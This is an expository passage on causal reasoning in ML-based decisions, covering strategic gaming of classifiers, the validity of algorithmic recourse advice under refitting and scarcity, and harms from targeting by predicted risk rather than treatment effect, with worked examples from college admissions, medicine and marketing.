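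*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule based only on causes can sometimes make no errors after people adapt to it. Such a rule accepts only people who meet a standard high enough to guarantee a good outcome whatever their hidden circumstances. For it to make no errors, everyone whose outcome depends on those circumstances must be able to make the effort needed to reach the standard. People who are certain to have a bad outcome can stay below it, because rejecting them is correct. No such standard exists in the college example, because no amount of practice makes skill certain.

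Other work combines changes to the model with advice. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, choose a model's weights by accounting for how its advice will change people's inputs and outcomes. They report that this reduces the incentive for gaming, such as opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. Their tests simulated people's responses and assumed the causal graph was known. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) assumes that institutions offering recourse can also detect cheating. In most of its simulated populations, everyone eventually improves, but people with poor qualifications go back to faking when nearly all institutions are less strict.

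### Should improvement come first?

König and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should recommend only actions that improve the outcome. A lender that recommends gaming the model and promises a loan in return has committed to lending to people it expects to default. If it makes no promise, applicants may follow the advice and still be refused because the model has changed. Someone who has become likely to repay needs a promise less, since any accurate later model should predict that they will repay.

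This argument is strong, but a person who improves may still be rejected, because even an accurate model makes mistakes about some individuals. Improvement may also not be enough when places are scarce. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, acknowledge that the threshold for a limited good may rise as more people qualify. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies how a rising threshold can invalidate advice even if the scoring model stays the same.

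A rejected person may also deserve a different decision without having to improve. Of the college's applicants with C = −1 and E = −1, 8% are already skilled, and telling them to practise more makes them do extra work because of the college's mistake. König and colleagues reply that recourse and contesting a decision are separate goals. They give the example of someone refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would not help this person challenge the refusal, but an explanation showing that the model relied on their country of origin would.

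König and colleagues used the same distinction in their 2021 paper to answer the objection that explanations should be faithful to the model and therefore show how to game it. They recommend giving such explanations to anyone who asks, but guaranteeing acceptance only for actions that bring real improvement. This reply is convincing if people have a practical way to contest a decision. An explanation of the formula is not enough for the skilled applicant with a bad score, and a second test would help that applicant more than either the explanation or the advice.

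The objection is more serious when the criterion is unjust. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that a child-welfare score based partly on a family's use of public services could discourage families from claiming food stamps or public housing. A family that avoids these services to lower its score is gaming in the technical sense, because its children are no safer. But the family is hard to blame, since it may lose help it needs because the score is badly designed.

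Miller and colleagues point out that people usually judge gaming from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite research by Jenna Burrell and others, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over decisions about them. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. They add that the outcome can be hard to define, as in hiring, where an employer's idea of a good employee may be unfair.

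The argument about official advice still largely holds despite these concessions. A lender with a fair criterion has good reason not to recommend gaming it, and a lender with an unfair criterion should change it instead of telling people how to get around it. But it doesn't follow that a person is wrong to game an unfair system, or that a friend or lawyer is wrong to help them.

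## Does the advice still hold when many people follow it?

So far, the advice has gone to one applicant at a time while the model stayed the same. But if a company gives similar advice to thousands of people, those who follow it will appear in its later records. When the company refits its model to those records, the new model may reject the profiles that the company told people to reach. This is a case of performativity, in which a deployed model or its advice changes the data later used to judge or retrain the model.

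*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs. In its records, good engineers tend to have either a master's degree in the subject or a busy GitHub account. The company could advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or to post code every day. The degree teaches programming, so later models should still count it in an applicant's favour. But some tools post daily changes automatically. If many applicants use them, a busy account will no longer distinguish good engineers from others, a refitted model will give it little weight, and the company will reject the people who followed its advice to post daily.

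König and colleagues call a method of giving advice performatively valid if a refitted model still accepts every profile that the original model accepted. They assume that the company refits its model to a mixture of records:

P_mixed = (1 − w) · P_before + w · P_after

P_before describes all applicants before anyone acted, and P_after describes the rejected applicants after they follow the advice. The refitted model is the best possible one for a mixture of the two, where w is the weight of the new records, and the cut-off for acceptance stays the same. The advice has to hold for every value of w, since applicants can't know how many others will follow it.

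### What happens when the college refits its model

In the college example, practice C affects skill Y, which affects the test score E. The college accepts anyone with C + E ≥ 0, because at least 50% of applicants with such a profile are skilled (Y ≥ 0). If every rejected applicant gets hold of the test questions and raises E just enough to pass, those with C = 0 end up with E = 0. Before they did this, exactly 50% of applicants with C = 0 and E = 0 were skilled.

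The gamers with this profile are a different group. The college had rejected them, so their original scores were below 0, and seeing the questions did not change their skill. Write U for the noise in skill and V for the noise in the test score. With C = 0, skill is U and the original score was U + V, so the share of skilled people among these gamers is

P(U ≥ 0 | U + V < 0) = P(U ≥ 0 and U + V < 0) / P(U + V < 0) = (1/8) / (1/2) = 25%

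The 1/8 comes from plotting U and V as a point on a plane. They are independent with the same normal distribution, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The points with U ≥ 0 and U + V < 0 fill a 45-degree wedge, which is an eighth of the full circle.

If the college rounds its scores, some applicants will have this profile without gaming. Suppose 40% of the people with the profile are gamers. The share who are skilled is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%, so the refitted model rejects everyone with the profile, including those who didn't game. Any proportion of gamers would have the same result, because the profile was exactly at the cut-off.

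The same thing happens to gamers with more or less practice. Each had less than a 50% chance of being skilled when the college rejected them, and they have the same chance now. But the college discovers this only after admitting some gamers and seeing how skilled they are, so the first people to follow the advice get in and later followers do not.

Applicants who reach the same profile by practising are as likely to be skilled as the people who already had it, so refitting the model with them included should not change its prediction for that profile.

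### When advice to improve also fails

König and colleagues prove that the original and refitted models agree on the accepted profiles if and only if, among people with the same inputs, knowing who acted on advice does not help predict the outcome. If there are no hidden confounders, this condition can fail in only two ways. The advice may tell people to change a direct effect of the outcome, such as the test score. Or effects of the outcome may influence who receives advice or what it recommends, even if the advice is to change a cause.

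A numerical version of the hiring example shows how advice to get a degree can fail. Half the applicants have a degree. Applicants' levels of autonomy, which the company cannot see, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without a degree need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree has a busy GitHub account, but applicants without a degree have a busy account only if they are qualified.

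The company therefore accepts people with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and people with only a busy account, all of whom are qualified. It rejects people with neither, whose autonomy must be 0.55 or less. Suppose all the rejected people get a degree, and their accounts become busy too. Those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 are now qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18%, of them. If the newcomers make up a fifth of the people with a degree and a busy account, the qualified share of that group falls to 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 48%. The refitted model then rejects everybody with a degree.

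The degree made some people qualified who had not been before, and nobody gamed anything. But the new records lack information that was in the old ones. A company could tell from an inactive account that a person without a degree had low autonomy, but it cannot judge the autonomy of a person with a degree from a busy account. If it kept the old applications, it could still tell the two groups apart.

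The individual version of improvement-focused recourse would not have recommended the degree, because an 18% chance of being qualified is far below any sensible target. The subgroup version would have recommended it with a 50% target, since 55% of the whole population would be qualified with a degree.

A company can prevent both kinds of failure by removing every effect of the outcome from its model and its advice, but this may make the model much less accurate. König and colleagues therefore look for conditions under which the company can keep these inputs, as long as the advice never tells people to change them. They prove that such advice is performatively valid in two situations:

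- **The noise is new each time.** A patient in a closed psychiatric facility asks to spend a day outside, and the staff decide using a general risk score and a short examination of the patient's mood. The weather and the choice of questions change daily, so yesterday's result reveals nothing about today's noise.
- **The noise stays the same, but the inputs reveal it equally well before and after the action.** In the college example, the gap E − C equals the sum of the two noises both before and after an applicant practises. The condition holds whenever the equations are linear and the noise is added to them, and in some cases where the noise multiplies the other causes.

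Advice to change an effect has no such protection. If patients learn to give better answers in the examination, the answers stop being informative, and a refitted model relies more on the general risk score. Patients with a poor general score who passed the old model by giving better answers then fail the new one.

### How large the effect was in simulations

König and colleagues tested this in five artificial settings and one based on real data about students' admission scores and first-year college grades. Each setting had one cause of the outcome and one effect of it. They made the effect easier to change, so counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended changing it, while the improvement-focused method recommended changing the cause. Everyone followed the advice exactly, and the unobserved factors affecting each person stayed the same. The researchers then refitted the model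 to data with a third of the records from people who had acted on the advice.

The table shows the difference in acceptance rate, in percentage points, between the original model and the refitted one for people who had followed the advice. The results for the two causal methods come from their individual versions.

| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
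| Linear, noise added | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Non-linear, noise added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Non-linear, noise multiplied | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

After a single refit, the advice to change an effect became almost worthless in every setting except the non-linear one with multiplied noise. In that setting, people who followed a counterfactual explanation also had a lower chance of a good outcome than others with the same profile, by 16 percentage points on average, but this seldom put them below the cut-off.

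The improvement-focused method did better than the theorems guarantee, since three of the artificial settings do not meet the theorems' noise condition. In the cubic setting, its individual version changed the relationship between inputs and outcome, but in the applicants' favour. The degree example shows that this does not always happen. The experiments cover only one round of advice and refitting, and they assume correct causal knowledge. The researchers chose which input was easier to change, so the results show the damage when people change effects, but not how often real advice would tell them to.

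### Retraining until the model settles

A company that retrains regularly changes its model, sees people respond, and then changes it again. Avasarala and colleagues study whether this process settles down. They look for a stable model, meaning one that retraining would reproduce after people have responded to it.

In their set-up, the model is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each person receives advice to take the action that maximises the predicted score minus the effort required. The effects of that action then spread through a known causal graph to the other inputs and the real outcome. The company fits new weights to the resulting data, and the cycle repeats. Because the advice is designed only to raise the score, only the choice of weights can protect against gaming.

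Avasarala and colleagues prove that full retraining approaches a stable model, given enough data, if

κ < γ / (βΛ)

Here κ is how strongly people respond, and Λ is how strongly their actions spread to other inputs and to the outcome. Both are larger when actions take less effort. For the error that training minimises, γ is how sharply it curves around the best weights, and β is how quickly its slope can change when the weights or the data change. Retraining is therefore safest when each new model changes people's behaviour only a little. If people respond strongly, the company may overcorrect. It could cut the weight on a test score because people are gaming it, find that the score has become informative once they stop, and raise the weight again.

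They tried full retraining for up to 100 rounds on two datasets. On simulated loan applications with seven inputs, the model settled quickly when responses were weak but never settled at the response strengths κ = 5, 10 or 15. On records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds at every strength tested. Adjusting the weights slightly in each round, instead of refitting them, gave steady progress on both datasets but didn't always finish within the rounds allowed.

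After people responded, the stable models also had lower error than a model trained as if nobody would respond, and the advantage grew with κ. However, the theorem is little practical help here, because it guarantees convergence only for κ below about 0.00000001. A lender would have to use simulation or cautious trials to find out whether its own retraining settles. The Taiwanese results are also weak evidence about real repayment, because the researchers replaced the customers' actual defaults with probabilities from another model and estimated the strength of each causal link by regression.

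A model is stable when retraining no longer changes its weights. People may still be gaming some of its inputs in every round, so a stable model does not necessarily encourage improvement.

### When there are not enough places

Advice can also fail when the model never changes and everyone who follows the advice really improves. Suppose the college has places for only half its applicants, and everyone applies again the following year. The applicants it rejected practise until their predictions are exactly 0, the old cut-off. Those it accepted the first time still have predictions above 0, so they fill the places again and nobody who followed the advice gets in.

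Jabbari found much the same in simulations based on four real datasets and two artificial ones. Advising every rejected applicant who could reach the old threshold to do so took effort, but barely raised the share accepted compared with giving no advice. The number of places also limits how many can get in, whatever the advice. If there are places for a share s of the population, at most s/(1 − s) of rejected applicants can get in next time, even if they take every place. That is two thirds of them if there are places for 40% of the population, and a quarter if there are places for 20%.

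Aiming higher helps some people, but it takes more effort. One test on Californian income data used a method that set each person a separate target. Raising the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5 units increased the share of rejected applicants who got in from 9.6% to 51.4%, while the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11 units. Giving everybody the same, well-chosen target achieved about the same acceptance rate with an average effort of only 0.61 units. The number of places was fixed, so each rejected applicant who got in displaced somebody else.

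Advising fewer people may spare some of them wasted effort. In one of the artificial populations, Jabbari compared advising only selected applicants with giving the same targets to everyone who could reach them. Advising everyone raised the acceptance rate only from 13.9% to 14.4% but more than doubled the effort made by people who were rejected again. But selection can be unfair. On another dataset, the method advised 84% of the eligible men and 67% of the eligible women. It raised the acceptance rate by 23 percentage points for rejected men and 11 for rejected women.

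New applicants make the threshold still harder to predict. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 rounds of applications for 10 places per round, with 100 applicants at the start and between 8 and 12 new ones each round. They measured "recourse reliability", the share of people accepted among those who reach the previous threshold after receiving advice. In one version, people either met the old threshold exactly or did nothing. Reliability in that version fell close to zero when each rejected applicant had at least about a 50% chance of acting and at least nine new people arrived per round.

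The threshold can also fall, as it did in some of the simulations when there were fewer newcomers than places. People who had followed the advice then got in, but had worked harder than they needed to. Fonseca and colleagues found that the threshold rarely stayed the same over time.

*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) points out that even with several lenders, the advice that is easiest to follow may lead many applicants to the same lender, which cannot accept them all. The paper calculates how to divide applicants among lenders to keep total effort low, and how moving capacity between lenders would help. If there are fewer places than applicants overall, some applicants will not get a loan, however good their advice is. The method also needs a central planner to coordinate the lenders, and a competitive loan market does not have one.

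### What an honest promise could contain

Fonseca and colleagues suggest telling people their chance of acceptance if they make certain changes by a certain date. A lender could estimate this chance from the results of earlier applicants who followed similar advice. It should also give the chance for people who reapply without making the changes, since some of them would be accepted anyway.

A lender could go further than forecasting approval and guarantee a loan to anyone who makes the changes by a given date, even if a later model would reject them. This is sensible only if the changes make people likely to repay. When the number of loans is limited, the lender can't guarantee more than it has, and each loan it reserves is unavailable to new applicants.

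The expiry date matters because advice is harder to follow the longer it has to stay valid. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) trained a system to choose a target score high enough to last for a set number of rounds. In their simulations, applicants could fail to make a change, wait before reapplying or give up. When the advice was to reach the latest threshold, only about 40% of those who followed it fully and reapplied got in. The trained system could raise this to about 95%, but it had to recommend larger changes, so fewer people managed to make them. That share fell further as the time the advice had to last rose from one round to five.

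The guarantee that Ceccon and colleagues claim for their advice over the chosen period is a success rate measured in simulations, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove training will find a good solution. Their method also treats the inputs as independent and aims only at acceptance, so it could recommend gaming the model.

An expiry date is useful only if people can finish in time. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, note that a master's degree takes years to complete and longer to affect someone's salary. Meanwhile, inflation and other trends can change an applicant's circumstances enough to make the advice fail, even if the lender never changes its model. In their simulations, existing methods, including those designed to tolerate uncertainty about the applicant, failed more often as these trends grew stronger. De Toni and colleagues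 propose calculating advice for the date when the person will finish acting on it. This requires forecasting how applicants' circumstances will change, so the quality of the advice depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

If a lender can promise a decision for only six months and the recommended degree takes two years, the promise is no use to anyone who starts the degree now. The lender could still tell them how much the degree is likely to improve their ability to repay, if it has good evidence. It should add that it doesn't know whether the improvement will be enough to get a loan in two years.

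## What harm comes from treating a predicted risk as a guide to action?

A prediction can mislead the organisation that makes it as well as the people who receive its advice. Colleges, companies and hospitals often have too little money or staff to help everyone, so they use a model to choose whom to help. The usual method, risk targeting, predicts how badly each person will do without help and starts with those at greatest risk. Effect targeting starts with the people whose outcomes the help would change most.

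Let Y₀ be a person's outcome without help and Y₁ their outcome with it. For someone with inputs x, risk targeting needs only E[Y₀ | x], which an organisation can estimate from the records of people it did not help. Effect targeting needs the treatment effect, E[Y₁ − Y₀ | x], which is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person.

If the people at greatest risk also gain most from help, choosing by risk and choosing by benefit select the same people. This is plausible, since people at high risk have the most room to improve. But some of them may be in so much trouble that a little help makes no difference.

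An organisation that treats a predicted risk as a guide to action may give help to people who gain little from it while others miss out. Its action may also leave somebody worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Reminding students to apply for aid

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural-science organisation ideas42 ran randomised trials of reminders with over 53,000 community-college students. The control group received the colleges' usual emails, and the other students received extra emails and text messages, some of which told them where to get help with the form.

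*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) reports the measured effects of the reminders. They raised the share of students who applied by the June deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017, from 37% to 43%, and by 12.1 points in 2018, from 38% to 50%.

Athey and colleagues then asked which students a college should remind if it could contact only half of them. They used the 2017 trial, in which half of the 25,167 students got no extra reminders. Nobody had tried the targeting rules they compared, but because the trial assigned reminders at random, about half of the students a rule would select got them, and about half of those it would leave out did not. The researchers could estimate what the rule would have achieved from the application rates in these two groups. To keep the comparison fair, they built each rule with one part of the data and tested it on another.

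| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects according to a simpler model | About 75% |

Risk targeting would have done worse than choosing students at random. It would have raised the application rate only from 36.5% to about 38.5%, while targeting with the causal forest would have raised it to 41.2%, or about 27 more applications for every 1,000 students. This loss is estimated from measured effects, because no college used either rule.

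A causal forest repeatedly splits the students by characteristics such as age and grades to find groups in which the reminders had different effects, then averages the results over thousands of such splits. When Athey and colleagues checked the forest's estimates against the trial results, the real differences in effect between students were only about 55% to 79% as large as estimated.

The simpler model starts with each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder, and assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount:

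log-odds of applying = α(x) + β × (1 if reminded, 0 if not)

Here α(x) is the student's log-odds of applying without a reminder, and β is the effect of the reminder. Suppose a reminder multiplies the odds by 1.5. It would then raise a 10% chance of applying to 14%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 90% chance to 93%. The gain is largest for students in the middle, so the model ranks them first. In the trial, the best rule gave the lowest priority to the students least likely to apply.

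Athey and colleagues suggest that a reminder is a weak push that works best on students already close to applying. Students who had dropped out before the reminders were sent responded less than those still enrolled, though some did respond.

The predictions were useful once the researchers knew how they related to the effect of a reminder. Contacting the students most likely to apply also did well, and for large groups it did better than the causal forest. But a college with only its old records could not have known whether to start with the students most likely to apply or those least likely to. Starting with the least likely would have seemed natural, because those students appear to need the most help.

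The trial found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone from applying, so the harm from poor targeting is missed applications. A college could easily avoid this harm by texting every student, since text messages are cheap. Choosing which students to help matters more when the help is expensive, such as individual counselling, but the students who benefit most from counselling might not be those who benefit most from reminders.

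### Offers that make customers leave

Companies often predict which customers are about to leave and send them an offer. The marketing researcher Eva Ascarza tested this practice in two field experiments, published in 2018. A prize committee summarises the results in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*. In one experiment, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East offered some customers extra credit if they topped up their accounts.

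Ascarza used the results to predict which customers would respond to the offer. Targeting these customers instead of those most likely to leave reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made them even more likely to leave. A company that checked only the accuracy of its predictions could have kept paying for a campaign that caused customers to leave.

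*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* extends this idea by ranking customers by how much profit an offer would add after its cost. In two field experiments, campaigns that used this ranking were more profitable than those that used competing models.

*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a field experiment in which a company encouraged some of its customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of those who received no recommendation. This is surprising, because customers whose plan suits them get more from the service, so moving people to a suitable plan seems likely to make them stay. The paper suggests that the advice overcame people's reluctance to change plans and drew their attention to how they had been using the service.

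The measured harm from this advice was to the company. Some of the customers who left may have found a better deal elsewhere, so the result does not show that the advice was bad for them.

The recourse studies in the earlier sections do not provide similar evidence about rejected applicants, because none of them tracked real borrowers who had acted on the advice. The high failure rates in their simulations are a good reason for caution, but they do not show that anyone was actually harmed.

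### Predictions that come true because of the decision

A medical model can leave patients worse off and still look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen and works out when. The paper uses mathematics and numerical experiments without patient data, so its results do not show how often this happens in hospitals.

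One example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to use it less. It trains a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive for six months, and decides to treat only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones.

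Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of those patients survive for six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it.

| Policy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% |

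The new policy treats the patients who gain nothing and withholds treatment from those who would benefit. For every 200 patients, 20 more die within six months.

Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher chance of survival to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

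When a model only distinguishes two groups, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that its AUC is the average of two shares. In this case, they are the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of those who died who had fast ones. With 100 patients in each group, the AUC is

before: (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60
after: (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has stopped treating the patients predicted to die. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

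The treatment does not have to help only one group for this to happen. If a treatment helps some patients and harms none, and a hospital switches from treating everyone to treating only those with a good prognosis, the AUC can never fall. This is true whether or not the model was accurate on the old records. In numerical experiments with treatment effects of ordinary size, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

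A model's AUC can fall because using the model has helped patients. Suppose that two equally large groups have a 40% and a 10% risk of a heart attack, and nobody receives preventive medication. A hospital then uses a model to give medication to the high-risk group, which cuts that group's risk to 20%. The overall rate of heart attacks drops from 25% to 15%, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, because the two groups' risks are now closer together. If the hospital withdrew the model because of its lower AUC and went back to giving no medication, the rate of heart attacks would return to 25%.

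To interpret a change in the AUC, one therefore has to know how doctors treated patients before:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good prognosis treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Nobody treated | Only patients with a good prognosis treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
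| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these rules for a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors previously treated all patients alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. They recommend trials for new models, and offer the table as a way to check for harm after a hospital has introduced a model without proper testing.

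Another common check is calibration. When a calibrated model gives patients a 40% chance of survival, about 40% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if each group of patients either gets the same treatment as before or has the same outcomes under the new treatment. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not improved outcomes for any group.

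The radiotherapy model would fail the second check because it predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive, but only 20% do. This is a useful warning, but the hospital could easily draw the wrong conclusion and update the model. The new prediction of 20% would be calibrated under the new policy, but it would make treating these patients look even less worthwhile. Failing the check also does not prove harm, because the heart attack model loses its calibration when the medication works.

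The problem could arise in practice, because doctors sometimes treat patients less aggressively when their prognosis is poor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which aims to spare such patients treatment that is unlikely to help, though they give no evidence that it has harmed anyone. They also warn about groups that received poor care in the past. An accurate model will predict bad outcomes for these patients, and a doctor who concludes from this that treatment is futile will repeat the poor care.

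### The pneumonia patients with asthma

Good care in the past can be just as misleading. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. One model learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern in the records was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. The model correctly predicted outcomes for patients with asthma under the care they had been getting, but using it to send them home would have taken that care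 away.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they worried about similar mistakes that they could not find by inspecting the networks, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received especially intensive care.

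Researchers caught the danger in this famous case before any patient came to harm. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of model than those used in the 1990s on the records of 14,199 patients from the same project, and asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower it, and the researchers suspected the same explanation.

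The newer model shows each input's contribution as a graph, so a doctor can remove or redraw the asthma graph. This can prevent an obvious mistake, but only if the doctor recognises it. The records contain little information about how patients with asthma would do at home, so the corrected graph depends on medical judgement.

### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions need only a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker in a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The person with the umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, but the policymaker needs to know whether the dance causes rain.

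They express the difference in a formula. Let a be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, meaning how good the result is for the person deciding. The effect of a small change in the action is

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The term ∂π/∂a is what the action is worth if Y stays the same. A prediction of Y helps because this value can depend on Y, as an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains. The remaining part is how much the action changes Y, multiplied by how much a change in Y is worth. This part is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance is valuable only through any effect it has on the rain.

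Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of hip and knee replacement, which about 500,000 older Americans on Medicare, a public insurance programme, receive each year. The operation costs roughly $15,000 and is painful to recover from, but it improves quality of life for as long as the patient lives, so it is largely wasted on someone who dies soon afterwards. The researchers trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after the operation. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them.

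Among 32,695 other patients, about 4% died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving the operations of that highest-risk tenth to eligible people of average risk who had not had one. Across Medicare, the change would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people more likely to benefit.

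The hospital in the radiotherapy example also wanted to treat only patients who would live long enough to benefit. But radiotherapy affected how long patients lived, whereas a new hip should have little effect on survival after the first month. The prediction is sufficient for hip surgery because we know this about the operation, and we could not learn it from the model's accuracy.

For the rule to help, the patients who lose the operation must also not benefit more from it than those who get it instead. Kleinberg and colleagues found that signs of need, such as the number of doctor visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with the predicted risk of death. But in their simulation, the rule would also postpone operations for 38,533 people who would not have died, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. The model was also trained on data from people who had the operation. If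 doctors turned others down for health reasons that do not appear in insurance claims, those people may be at greater risk than the model predicts, and the saving would be smaller. Nobody has tested the rule on patients, so the evidence of benefit comes only from simulation.

A prediction can also be enough for inspections, because their immediate purpose is to find something that is already there. *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods* (Potash, 2017) describes a model for choosing which homes in Chicago to inspect for lead hazards. Potash used children's blood lead levels as a stand-in for hazards in their homes, and estimated that choosing 100 homes with the model instead of at random would raise the share with a problem by 28 percentage points. To learn how much the inspections improve children's health, however, the city would also have to study the effect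 of the repairs that follow.

Predictions can be very valuable when used for suitable decisions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each one produced large benefits at no net cost to the government. They argue for spending more on developing and carefully evaluating algorithms, not necessarily for using these particular ones more widely.

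### Risk targeting in five other trials

Other trials do not support concluding from the student trial that risk targeting is usually worse than chance. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) reanalysed five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training and smaller school classes in the United States, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution to prevent sore throats after surgery.

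In most of these trials, people at greater risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, and risk targeting tended to do better than choosing people at random. But the results were uncertain, and the confidence intervals for risk targeting and random choice overlapped in all five trials. For job training, people at high and low risk benefited about equally.

Grants and smaller classes are much larger interventions than a text message, which may explain part of the difference from the student trial. People in serious difficulty might benefit from money but not from a reminder. Sharma and Wilder did not test this explanation, and five trials are too few to establish a general pattern.

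Effect targeting was clearly better than risk targeting in only one of the five trials, the one on class sizes. It looked better in the job training trial, but the intervals overlapped, and there was no clear difference in the other three. Sharma and Wilder conclude that many trials have too few participants, or record too little about them, to predict who will benefit most.

A simulation tested what better predictions might achieve by giving a model partial information about how each person's outcome had turned out. Effect targeting then beat risk targeting by a wide margin in all five trials. The simulation probably overstates what better data would bring, because no real model could have this information and a person's outcome also reflects luck. The results with the inputs actually available show that organisations can count on little of this gain today.

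Sharma and Wilder also biased the simulated model by removing up to 40% of the records, including those of treated people who had done especially well. Targeting people by estimated effect still produced at least as much total benefit as targeting them by risk. An organisation that can't run a trial might therefore do better with imperfect estimates of the effect than with accurate predictions of risk. But the researchers chose the type and strength of the bias, and a hospital with records like those of the pneumonia patients could face a much worse bias.

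Some policymakers want to help the people who are worst off even if others would gain more. Sharma and Wilder tested when this preference would justify risk targeting by giving greater weight to benefits for people at high risk. Where effect targeting worked at all, risk targeting was usually justified only if a policymaker valued a benefit to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same benefit to someone at the 25th percentile. They add that a policymaker may think vulnerable people have a claim to help however much they gain from it. Concern for vulnerable people is a legitimate reason for risk targeting, but it differs from the belief that the people at greatest risk will benefit most, which was wrong for the students in New York.

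## Why can an agent trained on records misjudge its own actions?

In the previous section, hospitals and companies decided how to act on a model's prediction. Some AI systems, called agents, choose the action themselves. Developers often train an agent on records of experts at work. The agent learns to predict what an expert would do next, then takes that action. This method, called imitation learning, is a natural way to copy a chess player, because the player and the agent see the same board. It can fail when the expert's choices depended on something missing from the records.

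### The prize and the frog

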